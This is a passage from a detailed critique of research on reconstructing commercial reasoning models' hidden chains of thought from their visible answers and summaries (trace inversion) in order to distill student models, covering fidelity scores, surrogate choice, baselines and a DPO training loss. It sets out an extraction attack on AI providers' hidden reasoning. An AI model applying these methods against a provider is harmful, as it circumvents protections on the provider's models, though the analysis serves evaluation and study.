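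### How close the reconstructed traces come to R1's

The main measure of fidelity is token F1, the same 0-to-100 word-overlap score researchers used for hidden prompts. In the May tables, the scores with summaries are 35.4 for prompting alone, 52.8 for the inverter trained on R1-Weak, and 64.4 for the one trained on R1. Without summaries, they are 37.6, 49.0 and 57.1.

Prompting alone needs no surrogate, and R1 is the best surrogate possible for this victim, so the share of the gap between their scores that R1-Weak closes is a reasonable first estimate of how well a weak surrogate works. With summaries, that share is (52.8 − 35.4) ÷ (64.4 − 35.4), or 60%. Without them, it is 59%. The estimate depends heavily on the R1-trained inverter's score. In the March version, that inverter scored only 58.0 with summaries, while the other two scores were the same as in May, so the share would have been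 77%.

Other measures are less favourable to R1-Weak. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts matching runs of up to four words and penalises output that is too short.

| Measure, without summaries | Prompting alone | Trained on R1-Weak | Trained on R1 | Share of the distance covered by R1-Weak |
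|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 37.6 | 49.0 | 57.1 | 59% |
| ROUGE-1 | 28.3 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 52% |
| ROUGE-L | 18.0 | 21.7 | 28.0 | 38% |
| BLEU | 3.3 | 11.5 | 25.1 | 38% |
| ROUGE-2 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 38.9 | 24% |

R1-Weak does much better on single words than on words in sequence, but its reasoning isn't necessarily in the wrong order. The R1-trained inverter learned from the model that produced the reference traces, so it picked up R1's habitual phrases, which produce matching pairs and runs of words whatever the mathematics around them. Some of the gap that R1-Weak fails to close may therefore be due to phrasing. For the same reason, a share of 60% on token F1 doesn't mean that the inverter recovered 60% of the reasoning.

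The length of the traces affects the comparison too. Without summaries, the traces from prompting alone had an average length of 1,040, against 5,434 for the inverter trained on R1-Weak and 6,021 for the one trained on R1. ROUGE-1 is usually an F1 score, and a text of length *m* compared with one of length *n* can't score more than 2*m* ÷ (*m* + *n*), even if every word matches. Suppose that R1's real traces average about 6,000. The prompted traces could then score at most about 30, and they scored 28.3. This is a rough calculation, since lengths vary from problem to problem, but it suggests that nearly every word in the prompted traces had a counterpart in R1's and that they scored badly mainly because they were short. (Token F1 is apparently less sensitive to length. At 37.6, the prompted score is above that limit, which would make sense if the measure counts each distinct token only once.)

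A large part of the inverter's gain from a surrogate on these measures therefore comes from writing at length. This is useful if a student needs long working, but it is weak evidence that the inverter has reconstructed what R1 wrote.

### How much any two traces on the same problem overlap

Two long solutions to one problem share many words even if neither writer has seen the other's work, because they use the same numbers and symbols and often make the same intermediate calculations. Interpreting a token F1 of 52.8 therefore requires knowing what two separate attempts by R1 at the same question would score against each other, and what R1-Weak's own trace would score against R1's. The March version's fidelity tables include neither comparison, and its appendices contain only prompts and example traces.

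Tests on other models give some idea of the first figure. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports an average ROUGE-1 of about 60 and ROUGE-L of about 20 between two traces that the same open model wrote independently for the same mathematics problem. In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found a higher ROUGE-L, between 33 and 40, for pairs of traces that Qwen3-14B wrote for the same OpenThoughts questions under differently worded prompts. They consider the measure insufficient for judging whether two traces contain the same reasoning.

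These figures come from different models and partly from different problems, so they aren't directly comparable with the scores for R1. They do suggest that the highest realistic score is far below 100. Without summaries, the R1-trained inverter scored 65.4 on ROUGE-1 and 28.0 on ROUGE-L, about what one would expect from a second attempt by R1 at the same question. R1-Weak's inverter scored 47.5 and 21.7. It seems to fall short of a second attempt on ROUGE-1. On ROUGE-L it either matches one or falls well below, depending on which comparison is closer to R1's case.

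An example from the March version shows how overlap can arise without any recovery of the hidden trace. The problem is to count the non-zero terms left after expanding (*x* + *y* + *z*)<sup>2026</sup> + (*x* − *y* − *z*)<sup>2026</sup> and combining like terms. A term remains if the exponents of *y* and *z* add up to an even number, which gives 1,028,196 terms. R1's real trace and the one reconstructed with R1-Weak as surrogate open with the same few words, and in both, this condition comes from comparing the signs in the two expansions.

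Both traces also correct the same mistake, which is to assume that the exponents of *y* and *z* must each be even, when both can be odd. R1's trace corrects it by replacing the power 2026 with 2, where the term *yz* survives. The reconstructed trace uses the power 3 and counts three terms before identifying *xyz* as missing. The summary given to the inverter contains nothing about this mistake, so the inverter can't have recovered it from R1's hidden trace. It must have made the mistake independently, as many algebra students would. A measure of shared words, or even a reader looking for shared ideas, would still count this as a resemblance.

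Adding summaries gives better evidence that the inverter recovered part of R1's traces. The question is the same for any model, and most correct traces end in the same answer, but the summary depends on the particular trace R1 wrote, so it should help very little if the inverter only produces generic solutions. With summaries added, token F1 rose by 3.8 points for the inverter trained on R1-Weak and by 7.3 for the one trained on R1, but fell by 2.2 for prompting alone. An inverter apparently has to learn how a summary expands into a trace before it can use one, and it learned this only about half as well from R1-Weak's traces as from R1's. These gains are not conclusive, because a summary also contains hints about the solution that would bring any correct trace closer to R1's.

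The missing comparison with R1-Weak's own traces would be the most useful one for judging the surrogate. It requires only R1-Weak's attempts at the 10,000 questions that R1 answered. If these attempts overlapped with R1's traces as much as the reconstructed traces do, the inverter would have added nothing to fidelity, and the attacker could have done as well by running the surrogate on the victim's questions. If they overlapped much less, R1's answers and summaries must have helped the inverter produce traces closer to R1's reasoning. Scoring each reconstructed trace against R1's trace for an unrelated problem would also measure how much of the overlap is due to style alone.

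### Mistakes that overlap does not reveal

Fidelity scores also don't reflect whether the reconstructed reasoning is sound. In another exercise from the March version, a platoon has two soldiers left over whether it divides into brigades of 7 or of 12. The task is to find how many soldiers must join so that it divides evenly either way. The platoon's size is 2 more than a multiple of 84, so the answer is 82.

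The prompted version of this trace keeps the summary's headings and expands each point into a paragraph. The inverter trained on R1-Weak wrote something much more like a reasoning model's working. It set up the condition, worked out that 82 was needed whatever the platoon's size, and confirmed this for platoons of 2, 86 and 170. It then went over the problem again and wrote that 84 + (84 − 2) = 82. The left side is actually 166, but the line still ends in the right number, which was already in the inverter's input.

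A student model doesn't have the answer in its input, so it might learn from such a line that a calculation can be wrong as long as a plausible result follows. The surrogate had to find its own answers, which gives some protection against the harm of prompting a model to justify a given answer. But a surrogate that fails many problems writes many traces that end in wrong answers, and the loss trains the inverter to imitate bad traces as much as good ones. An attacker could discard the surrogate's wrong answers before training, but that would leave mostly the easier problems. Zhang and colleagues propose a later check, in which the attacker filters or corrects the reconstructed traces before the student trains on them, for example by running code or checking calculations with a tool.

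### A surrogate descended from the victim

R1-Weak was a convenient weak surrogate for attacking R1 because DeepSeek had made it by distilling R1 into Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) follows DeepSeek's choice of starting models and lists Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B among them.

This kind of training leads a model to write like its teacher. According to *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025), a distilled model's reasoning mimics its teacher's when both receive the same context, though the paper also attributes some of the distilled model's sentences to the model before distillation. The similarity extends to small habits. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) studied traces from two larger models that DeepSeek had also distilled from R1, and treated the words "Wait" and "Alternatively" as marking where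 one thought ends and the next begins. "Wait" appears in R1's published trace and in both traces reconstructed with R1-Weak as the surrogate.

The fidelity test therefore varies the surrogate's ability while keeping its manner of reasoning close to the victim's. It still shows that the surrogate's low ability did not ruin the inverter. R1-Weak is far worse than R1 at hard problems, yet an inverter trained on its traces produced long, R1-like working for questions that R1 had answered. But the test doesn't show how an inverter would do if its surrogate were both weak and unrelated to the victim, as is usual when attacking a closed model. Prompt inverters that read text lost between 18 and 22 points of token F1 when they moved from one company's chat model to another's, and nobody knows how much of a similar loss was avoided here because R1-Weak is descended from R1. A better test would attack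 R1 using a small reasoning model trained without R1's outputs as the surrogate.

The surrogate's traces may also have been unusually easy for the inverter to learn, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct belongs to the same family as the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Weak.

Fidelity can't be measured for a commercial victim, because only the provider has the real traces. Zhang and colleagues say that the reconstruction's accuracy doesn't matter in practice, as long as users can exploit a closed model to improve their own. That is a reasonable view of the attacker's interests, but the results for R1 can't show that anyone has recovered GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning. The evidence for the attack on that model has to come from the student's test scores.

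Length is one property of the hidden traces that an outsider can check. A typical GPT-5.4 mini trace is around 2,400 tokens long, according to OpenAI's billing counts. In the tests on R1, the inverter trained on R1-Weak wrote traces with a length of about 5,000, which may also be a token count. If it is, and the inverter keeps to the length it learned from its surrogate, as prompt inverters tended to do, its versions of GPT-5.4 mini's traces would be about twice as long as the originals.

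## Whether a student learns from the reconstructed traces

Zhang and colleagues judge the attack mainly by the student's test scores, so a reconstructed trace only has to fit the victim's visible output and contain enough information to train the student.

In one of their examples, the reconstruction looks more instructive than the real trace. The task is to show that *x*² + *y*² < 1 for positive numbers *x* and *y* with *x*³ + *y*³ = *x* − *y*. The published part of R1's trace starts several approaches and drops them. The reconstruction, from an inverter trained on R1's own traces, sets *t* = *y*/*x* and reduces the claim to *t*(2*t*² − *t* + 1) > 0, which is true for every positive *t*. A student would plausibly learn more from this version, although its fidelity score would be lower because it differs from R1's trace. Javaheri and colleagues, who go on to train their students with reinforcement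 learning, also require only that a trace be about as useful as the real one.

With the weak surrogate, the verdict on usefulness depends almost entirely on what the trained student is compared with.

### The tests and the students

Zhang and colleagues test their students on MATH500's 500 mathematics problems, JEEBench's broader science problems, and LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests and scores each program by running it. It also records each problem's release date, so testers can choose problems too recent to have been in a model's training data.

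The main student is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and every trained copy of it uses the same training settings. Only the training material differs:

- The untouched student gets no training, and costs the attacker nothing.
- Training on R1-Weak's traces and answers requires the surrogate but no victim.
- Training on the victim's answers, with or without its summaries, uses what the victim provides but no inverter.
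- Training on reconstructed traces, followed by the victim's answers, is the full attack.
- Training on the victim's real traces gives the real-trace reference, which is possible only for R1.

R1-Weak is the surrogate for all reconstructed traces in the table. Entries marked "March" come from the earlier version of the paper, which used GPT-5 mini as the commercial victim.

| What the Qwen student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
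|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untouched) | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| R1-Weak's traces and answers | 63.2 | 19.7 | 22.9 |
| R1's answers (March) | 61.0 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| R1's answers and summaries (March) | 63.0 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| Traces reconstructed from R1's answers | 66.4 | 29.7 | 26.2 |
| Traces reconstructed from R1's answers and summaries | 71.8 | 36.3 | 30.9 |
| R1's real traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 (March) |
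| GPT-5 mini's answers (March) | 58.0 | 21.5 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries (March) | 56.8 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| Traces reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 |

### How the baseline decides the verdict

The last row is the realistic attack, with a weak surrogate and a closed commercial victim. Whether it succeeded depends on which other row serves as the baseline:

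| Baseline for the student trained through GPT-5.4 mini | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries (March) | +16.4 | +19.9 | +13.2 |
| GPT-5 mini's answers (March) | +15.2 | +10.1 | +8.1 |
| R1-Weak's traces and answers | +10.0 | +11.9 | +2.7 |
| Untouched student | +2.0 | +3.3 | −3.3 |

A student trained on the reconstructed traces outscores every trained baseline on all three tests, but it scores only slightly higher than the original student on two tests and lower on the third. Zhang and colleagues call the comparison with surrogate traces critical, because an attacker would not need the inverter if those traces taught a student equally well. That is true, but the attacker could also leave the student as it was, since it scores 71.2% without further training and 63.2% after training on R1-Weak's traces.

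The paper's headline numbers use the most favourable baseline. The March abstract reports that Qwen scored 77.6% on MATH500 after training on traces reconstructed with the strong surrogate, R1, compared with 56.8% after training on GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries. But Qwen scored 71.2% before any of this training, so 14.4 of the 20.8 points only bring it back to where it started. The March table for GPT-5 mini omits the students' scores before training, which appear in the tables for R1. Shen and colleagues use a similar baseline when introducing their results for GPT-5.6-Luna, another commercial model. They report gains of 8.9 points on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and 6.4 on MATH500 over a student trained only on the final responses.

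The 2.0-point gain on MATH500 is ten problems. For a score near 72% on 500 problems, the standard error from the choice of problems alone is about 2 points, and training adds more variation. When Lee and colleagues trained one model three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, it scored 64.2%, 71.8% and 66.0% on MATH500. That case was unusually unstable, and repeated runs on each of their better training sets scored within a point of each other. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so a gain of 2 or 3 points could be chance. The 8.0-point gain on JEEBench with R1 as victim is harder to attribute to chance.

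The May version may have carried over its scores for GPT-5.4 mini from earlier results for GPT-5 mini. The March version lists the same three scores, 73.2, 31.6 and 25.6, for a student trained through the older model. Two different victims are unlikely to produce students whose scores match to a tenth of a point on three tests.

### Why training can make a student worse

Qwen's developers had already tuned it to write out its working on problems like these. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on short answers distorts this behaviour, because those answers contain little more than a result. A language model does part of its intermediate calculation in the text it writes, so a student that learns to write fewer steps has fewer intermediate results to use in reaching its answer.

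Training on GPT-5 mini's summaries lowered Qwen's JEEBench score from 21.5% to 11.7%, while training on R1's summaries raised it slightly, from 21.6% to 24.0%. This may be because R1's summaries, which an auxiliary model wrote, keep more of the actual deductions. The commercial summary in the vector exercise describes each step without carrying it out, and a student trained on thousands of these may learn to mention a calculation and then state a result without working it out.

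The other student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 42.1% on MATH500 before training, 44.0% after training on R1's answers, and 11.6% after training on GPT-5 mini's. The model seems unlikely to have lost most of its mathematical ability by training on correct answers. Some of the drop may be due to formatting, if the student stopped presenting its results in a form the scorer can parse.

R1-Weak's traces also hurt the student that trained on them, although R1-Weak scores 81.4% on MATH500, 18 points above that student. A student can learn to write at length without learning to finish. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the student trained on solutions written to reach a known answer gave no readable answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the student trained on solutions written without knowing the answer. Wang found that students whose scores collapsed repeated sentences with small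 changes or derived the same result over and over. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their students failed to finish, though this would be easy to count.

A weak surrogate also makes more mistakes, but a trace with a wrong final answer can still be useful. *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026) trained four students on school arithmetic with correct solutions only, and then with some incorrect ones mixed in. Incorrect solutions with many valid steps raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 points, while those with few valid steps lowered it for every student. On problems far beyond its ability, a weak surrogate presumably writes more solutions with few valid steps.

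How much a student can lose depends on its starting score. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before training, so it had little to gain, and training on solutions written to reach a known answer lowered its score by 16 points. A weaker model, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, started at 79.6%. Training on the same kind of solutions raised its score to 82.4%, and training on solutions written without the answer raised it to 89.7%. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen student was already tuned for MATH-500, so on that test it looks more like Qwen3-8B.

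Training on a victim's visible output can also help a student. Yu and colleagues trained the same Qwen and Llama models on explanations of answers from two newer victims, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, and both students improved on all four tests. The damage in Zhang and colleagues' baselines therefore depends on the form of the output and the training recipe. Part of the reconstructed traces' apparent gain over those baselines is only the absence of that damage, so the traces look better than they are.

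### How much of the gap the student closed

The share of capability recovered is measured from the untouched student's score. For GPT-5.4 mini on MATH500, it is (73.2 − 71.2) ÷ (91.4 − 71.2), or about 10%. It would be about 35% if measured from the score of the student trained on R1-Weak's traces.

| | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini's own score | 91.4 | 85.1 | 66.9 |
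| Student trained through GPT-5.4 mini | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 |
| Share of the gap closed | 10% | 6% | −9% |
| R1's own score | 91.6 | 87.1 | 74.9 |
| Student trained through R1 | 71.8 | 36.3 | 30.9 |
| Share of the gap closed | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| R1-Weak's own score | 81.4 | 32.6 | 27.6 |

If the student in the second row actually trained on GPT-5 mini's outputs, the first two shares would hardly change, since GPT-5 mini scored 92.0% and 82.4% on those benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 28.2%, slightly below the student's score before this training, so there would have been no gap to close.

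These shares are small, but much of the shortfall on JEEBench comes from the student rather than the traces. Training on 10,000 of R1's real traces raised Qwen's score there by 15.4 points, and training on the traces reconstructed with a weak surrogate raised it by 8.0, about half as much. This is the strongest result in favour of a weak surrogate, though R1-Weak itself learned to reason from R1. The same calculation is of little use on MATH500, because the real traces raised the score by only 1.0 point in the May version and by 8.6 in the March version.

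R1-Weak's own scores are a harder baseline for the student to beat. With GPT-5.4 mini as the victim, the student scored below R1-Weak on all three tests, by 8.2 points on MATH500, 1.0 on JEEBench and 2.0 on LiveCodeBench. The attacker already has R1-Weak, which anyone can download and which, at 1.5 billion parameters, is much smaller than the student. On these three tests, the attacker would have done better to use this surrogate than to attack GPT-5.4 mini. With R1 as the victim, the student beat R1-Weak by 3.7 points on JEEBench and 3.3 on LiveCodeBench but scored 9.6 points lower on MATH500.

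An attacker might want to add reasoning to a general-purpose Qwen model because it may be better than R1-Weak at other things, such as conversation. An attacker interested only in reasoning would more naturally try to improve the best reasoning model available. Zhang and colleagues did not use R1-Weak as a student, so it remains open whether traces from an inverter trained on R1-Weak could improve R1-Weak itself.

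### A second student, and the programming results

Llama started from lower scores and had more room to improve. These figures are from the March version:

| What the Llama student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untouched) | 42.1 | 16.6 | 13.1 |
| R1-Weak's traces and answers | 48.8 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| Traces reconstructed from R1's answers | 44.8 | 16.3 | 9.2 |
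| Traces reconstructed from R1's answers and summaries | 50.2 | 24.2 | 8.8 |
| Traces reconstructed from GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries | 48.3 | 16.8 | 10.2 |
| R1's real traces | 64.4 | 28.1 | 10.4 |

With GPT-5 mini as the victim, Llama gained 6.2 points on MATH500 over its score before training. It gained slightly more from R1-Weak's own traces, so the victim and the inverter added nothing on this benchmark. Llama's JEEBench score did not change with GPT-5 mini as the victim. With R1 as the victim, it rose by 7.6 points, about two-thirds of the gain from R1's real traces.

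Even the improvement on MATH500 is uncertain, because Llama's score before fine-tuning is uncertain. Yu and colleagues measured the same Llama model at 49.6% on this test, 7.5 points higher than Zhang and colleagues did. Compared with 49.6%, one of the two students trained with summaries would have gained 0.6 points and the other would have lost 1.3. Scores from different laboratories aren't strictly comparable, since prompts and scoring rules differ. But if Llama scored lower in Zhang and colleagues' test partly because its answers were in an unexpected format, some of its gain may come from learning the format. The two groups' scores for Qwen before fine-tuning are close, at 70.9% and 71.2%.

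On LiveCodeBench, every trained Llama student did worse than the original model. Training on R1's real traces also lowered Llama's score, so the reconstruction can't be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues suspect that learning R1's wordy style, which suits mathematics, may interfere with Llama's existing way of writing code. Qwen gained 2.0 points on this test with R1 as the victim and lost 3.3 with GPT-5.4 mini.

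Other groups have had very different results with trace inversion on programming. Yu and colleagues used it as a baseline in *Stepwise-Querying*. On LiveCodeBench, their Qwen student rose from 29.1% to 39.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as victim and to 40.5% with GLM-5.2, while Llama rose from 10.9% to 16.7% and 16.1%. Both students also improved on the other three tests. This is the best independent evidence that a student can learn from inverted traces, but *Stepwise-Querying* doesn't name the surrogate behind the inverter, so the results don't show that a weak one is enough. Asking the victim for a full explanation in a single request worked nearly as well in most cases. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as victim, Qwen reached 75.3% on MATH-500 this way and 75.4% with trace inversion.

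Wang got the opposite result. He applied trace inversion to the answers of GPT-6.1-Sol, a closed OpenAI model, in 5,000 examples from coding-agent sessions. Partway through training, the student solved 22.0% of the problems on one programming test and 42.6% on another. By the end it solved 3.7% and 6.6%. When trained on traces that Wang's own generator wrote for the same answers, the student solved 59.2% and 60.1%. He describes the inverted traces as generic narration that often restated the answer instead of deriving it. Like his other results, these come from single runs, and he promotes a competing service and doesn't name the surrogate. Agent sessions also differ greatly from the self-contained questions for which Zhang and colleagues designed their inverter, so the collapse may be due more to the material than to the method.

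### When the victim shows no summary

Some victim models show only an answer, so Zhang and colleagues trained a separate inverter for this case and tested it with R1 as the victim. With R1-Weak as the surrogate, the Qwen student scored 66.4% on MATH500 and 26.2% on LiveCodeBench, 4.8 and 2.7 points below its scores before training. It scored 29.7% on JEEBench, a gain of 1.4 points. The Llama student gained 2.7 points on MATH500, less than it gained from R1-Weak's traces, and did not improve on the other tests.

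Zhang and colleagues call this a success because the Qwen student beat the one trained on R1-Weak's traces on all three tests. But it is a failure for an attacker who could have kept the untouched student. They did not run such a test on a commercial victim with R1-Weak as the surrogate, so it is unknown whether GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone would do better.

Adding summaries raised the Qwen student's scores by 5.4, 6.6 and 4.7 points, so it did better on all three tests than it had before training. With this surrogate, the traces appear to help the student a little when summaries are included and harm it otherwise. A commercial provider's summaries may help less because they resemble the inverter's training material less closely.

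### The missing control

Training a student on reconstructed traces differs in several ways from training it on R1-Weak's traces. The final answers come from the victim, which is a stronger model, so more of them are correct. A 7-billion-parameter inverter writes the reasoning instead of a 1.5-billion-parameter surrogate. For the Qwen student, the inverter is also a fine-tuned copy of the student's starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

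That last difference could matter a great deal. Wang suspects that students learn more easily from reasoning in the style of their own model family, and the Llama results are consistent with this. With R1 as the victim, Qwen scored 8.6 points higher on MATH500 when trained on reconstructed traces than when trained on R1-Weak's. With GPT-5.4 mini as the victim, it scored 10.0 points higher. For Llama, the differences were 1.4 and −0.5 points. Some of Qwen's gain might therefore have appeared regardless of which answers the inverter received.

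A researcher could test whether the victim's information matters by changing only the source of the answers and keeping the inverter, questions and student the same. In one run, the inverter would receive R1-Weak's own answers, with summaries of R1-Weak's traces. In another, it would receive public reference answers, such as published solutions to competition problems. If R1-Weak's answers produced an equally good student, the victim would have contributed nothing, and the gain would come from a larger model rewriting the surrogate's work. If only the reference answers did as well, the student would need correct answers, but they would not have to come from the victim. Neither run requires querying the victim. Zhang and colleagues do not report either run in the paper or its appendices.

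Every version of this control would carry the risk that Lee and colleagues identified, of reasoning backwards from a known answer, because the inverter always sees an answer. A researcher could check for this directly, with little effort, by counting how many reconstructed traces state the final answer in the first fifth of the reasoning. When Lee and colleagues made this count on solutions, it predicted the damage across eight models before any student was trained on the solutions.

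The experiments on R1 partly stand in for the run on public answers. R1's answers and traces are in the public OpenThoughts collection, so an attacker can use them without paying for access to a victim model. With an inverter trained on R1-Weak, a Qwen student trained on traces reconstructed from R1's answers and summaries scored 1.4 points lower on MATH500 than one trained on traces reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini's, but 4.7 points higher on JEEBench and 5.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench. On these figures, attacking the closed GPT-5.4 mini had no clear advantage over using free material. However, the comparison favours R1 because its summaries matched the inverter's training data. R1 is also about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini, while published solutions to harder problems may be weaker.

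Some evidence suggests that the victim's output shapes the reconstruction. Shen and colleagues gave their inverter the same MATH-500 question with responses from different models, all ending in the same answer. A judge model then compared a real trace from one of those models with two reconstructions, one made from that model's response and one from another model's. If the response made no difference, the judge would pick each reconstruction half the time. It picked the matching one in 57% to 65% of comparisons, counting ties as half, and in 61% for MiMo, a model family the inverter had not trained on.

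The inverter therefore uses more than the question and the final answer, although the effect is modest. Shen and colleagues note that the useful cues could include notation and phrasing as well as the solution's strategy. A student might gain a good deal from a better strategy but very little from a particular model's notation, and comparing traces doesn't show which of these the inverter picked up.

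## How much the surrogate's strength and variety matter

Attacking GPT-5.4 mini with R1-Weak as the surrogate made the Qwen student slightly better on two tests and worse on the third. A stronger surrogate might train a better inverter, and using several surrogates might prepare the inverter for victims that reason in different ways. Zhang and colleagues reran their attack with R1 in place of R1-Weak. Shen and colleagues trained an inverter on traces from four families of open models, but they also changed other parts of the method.

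### Replacing R1-Weak with R1

The table shows how many points each student gained when R1 replaced R1-Weak as the surrogate.

| Victim, and what the inverter received | Student | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, answers and summaries | Qwen | +2.6 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| R1, answers and summaries | Llama | +9.0 | +1.9 | +1.1 |
| R1, answers only | Qwen | +7.7 | +3.5 | +2.9 |
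| R1, answers only | Llama | +17.2 | +8.9 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, answers and summaries | Qwen | +2.8 | +12.1 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, answers and summaries | Llama | +4.1 | +3.1 | −0.2 |

R1 was the better surrogate in 16 of the 18 comparisons. With R1 as the victim, the surrogate's strength mattered much more when the inverter received no summaries. A summary supplies steps that the inverter would otherwise have to generate, so it seems to partly make up for a weak surrogate. A weak surrogate is therefore probably a bigger disadvantage when the provider shows only answers.

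The rows with GPT-5.4 mini as the victim are a fairer test of the surrogate's strength than those with R1. When R1 is both surrogate and victim, the surrogate is identical to the victim as well as stronger than R1-Weak, which can't happen in an attack on a closed model. In the GPT-5.4 mini rows, the two surrogates differ most on JEEBench, where Qwen scored 28.3% before training, 31.6% with R1-Weak as the surrogate and 43.7% with R1, so R1-Weak produced only about a fifth of R1's gain. With R1 as the victim, the two surrogates led to JEEBench scores less than a point apart, perhaps because R1-Weak had learned its reasoning from R1 and so suited that victim unusually well.

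Changes between the two versions of the paper make this comparison less certain. For the May version, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the auxiliary model's instructions so that its summaries would look more like OpenAI's. Its summaries of R1's traces had a median length of 537 tokens, close to the median for GPT-5.4 mini's summaries, and nearly the same share had bold headings. Qwen's MATH500 score with R1 as the surrogate changed between the versions, but its scores with R1-Weak may have been carried over from the March version. If so, the R1-Weak scores reflect the older victim and summary style, and some of R1's advantage may be due to the better summaries.

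### A strong surrogate can teach the student directly

An attacker who can use R1 as a surrogate already has R1's traces and can train the student on them without querying any victim. The May results allow a direct comparison:

| What the student trained on | Qwen: MATH500 | Qwen: JEEBench | Qwen: LiveCodeBench | Llama: MATH500 | Llama: JEEBench | Llama: LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
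| Nothing (untouched) | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 42.1 | 16.6 | 13.1 |
| R1's own traces and answers | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 | 59.6 | 23.8 | 9.8 |
| Traces reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 76.0 | 43.7 | 28.9 | 52.4 | 19.9 | 10.0 |
| Traces reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini's answers only | 71.8 | 41.6 | 27.7 | 47.2 | 16.6 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 6.3 | 1.4 |

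Compared with training on R1's traces, attacking GPT-5.4 mini raised Qwen's score by 3.8 points on MATH500, made no difference on JEEBench, and lowered it by 4.3 points on LiveCodeBench. Llama scored 7.2 points lower on MATH500 and 3.9 points lower on JEEBench with the attack than with R1's traces. The inverter greatly improved results over training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers, but added very little over training on R1's traces, which are free.

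This is unsurprising, because R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini overall and scores 8 points higher on LiveCodeBench, where learning through the victim hurt Qwen most. Zhang and colleagues likewise argue that a strong surrogate already supplies good traces, while the inverter has to produce them indirectly.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the Llama student on the reconstructed traces together with R1's own traces. It scored 51.6% on MATH500 and 19.9% on JEEBench, compared with 59.6% and 23.8% when trained on R1's traces alone. In a variant where the student saw only bare answers for programming questions, the combination reached 57.6% and 21.6%, still below R1's traces alone. Zhang and colleagues present both changes as improvements, which is true relative to the reconstructed traces. For an attacker who already has R1's traces, though, adding the victim's material apparently made the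 student worse. The results also seem noisy, since the Llama student trained only on reconstructed traces scored 50.2% and 15.5% in these runs but 52.4% and 19.9% in the main results, with what looks like the same set-up.

More queries helped. With R1 as the surrogate and 15,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen reached 80.8% on MATH500 and 44.5% on JEEBench, its best scores in the paper. A fair comparison would need a student trained on 15,000 of R1's own traces. Zhang and colleagues don't report one, although OpenThoughts contains many more than 15,000 of these traces.

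Zhang and colleagues expect trace inversion to be most useful when the victim is much stronger than the attacker's best surrogate. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. GPT-5.4 mini is much stronger than R1-Weak, but anyone who can download R1 has a better surrogate than R1-Weak. A test would need a victim that clearly outperforms every open model, an inverter trained on the best open model, and a second student trained directly on that open model's traces. A student could then learn more from the victim, but the inverter would also have to reconstruct the reasoning behind answers that no surrogate could have found. It isn't known which effect would be larger.

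### Four families of surrogates

An inverter trained on a single surrogate learns only that model's way of getting from question to answer. Shen and colleagues' alternative, Final-Output Preference Learning, trains one inverter on several surrogates and then applies it to any victim without adjustment.

Shen and colleagues started with 500 programming problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.5, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking each solved every problem, producing a real trace and a final response. Each model then received every problem and response, without the real trace, and wrote a synthetic trace that could have led to that response. Shen and colleagues kept the 433 problems with complete data. Each problem has four responses with four synthetic traces each, which gives 16 pairs of real and synthetic traces per problem, or 6,928 in total.

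The inverter, Qwen3-4B, learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model to favour one text over another. The loss for one pair is

*L*(θ) = −log σ( β × [ log( *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*z*<sup>+</sup> | *p*) ÷ *R*<sub>0</sub>(*z*<sup>+</sup> | *p*) ) − log( *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*z*<sup>−</sup> | *p*) ÷ *R*<sub>0</sub>(*z*<sup>−</sup> | *p*) ) ] )

Here *p* is the question with the visible response, *z*<sup>+</sup> is the real trace and *z*<sup>−</sup> is the synthetic one. *R*<sub>θ</sub> is the inverter during training, and *R*<sub>0</sub> is a frozen copy from before training. The function σ(*u*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*u*</sup>) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, which Shen and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the bracket affects the loss. The bracket measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the real trace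 than that of the synthetic one. The two copies are identical at the start, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the real trace's log-probability by 10 and lowers the synthetic trace's by 10, the bracket becomes 20, σ(0.1 × 20) is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

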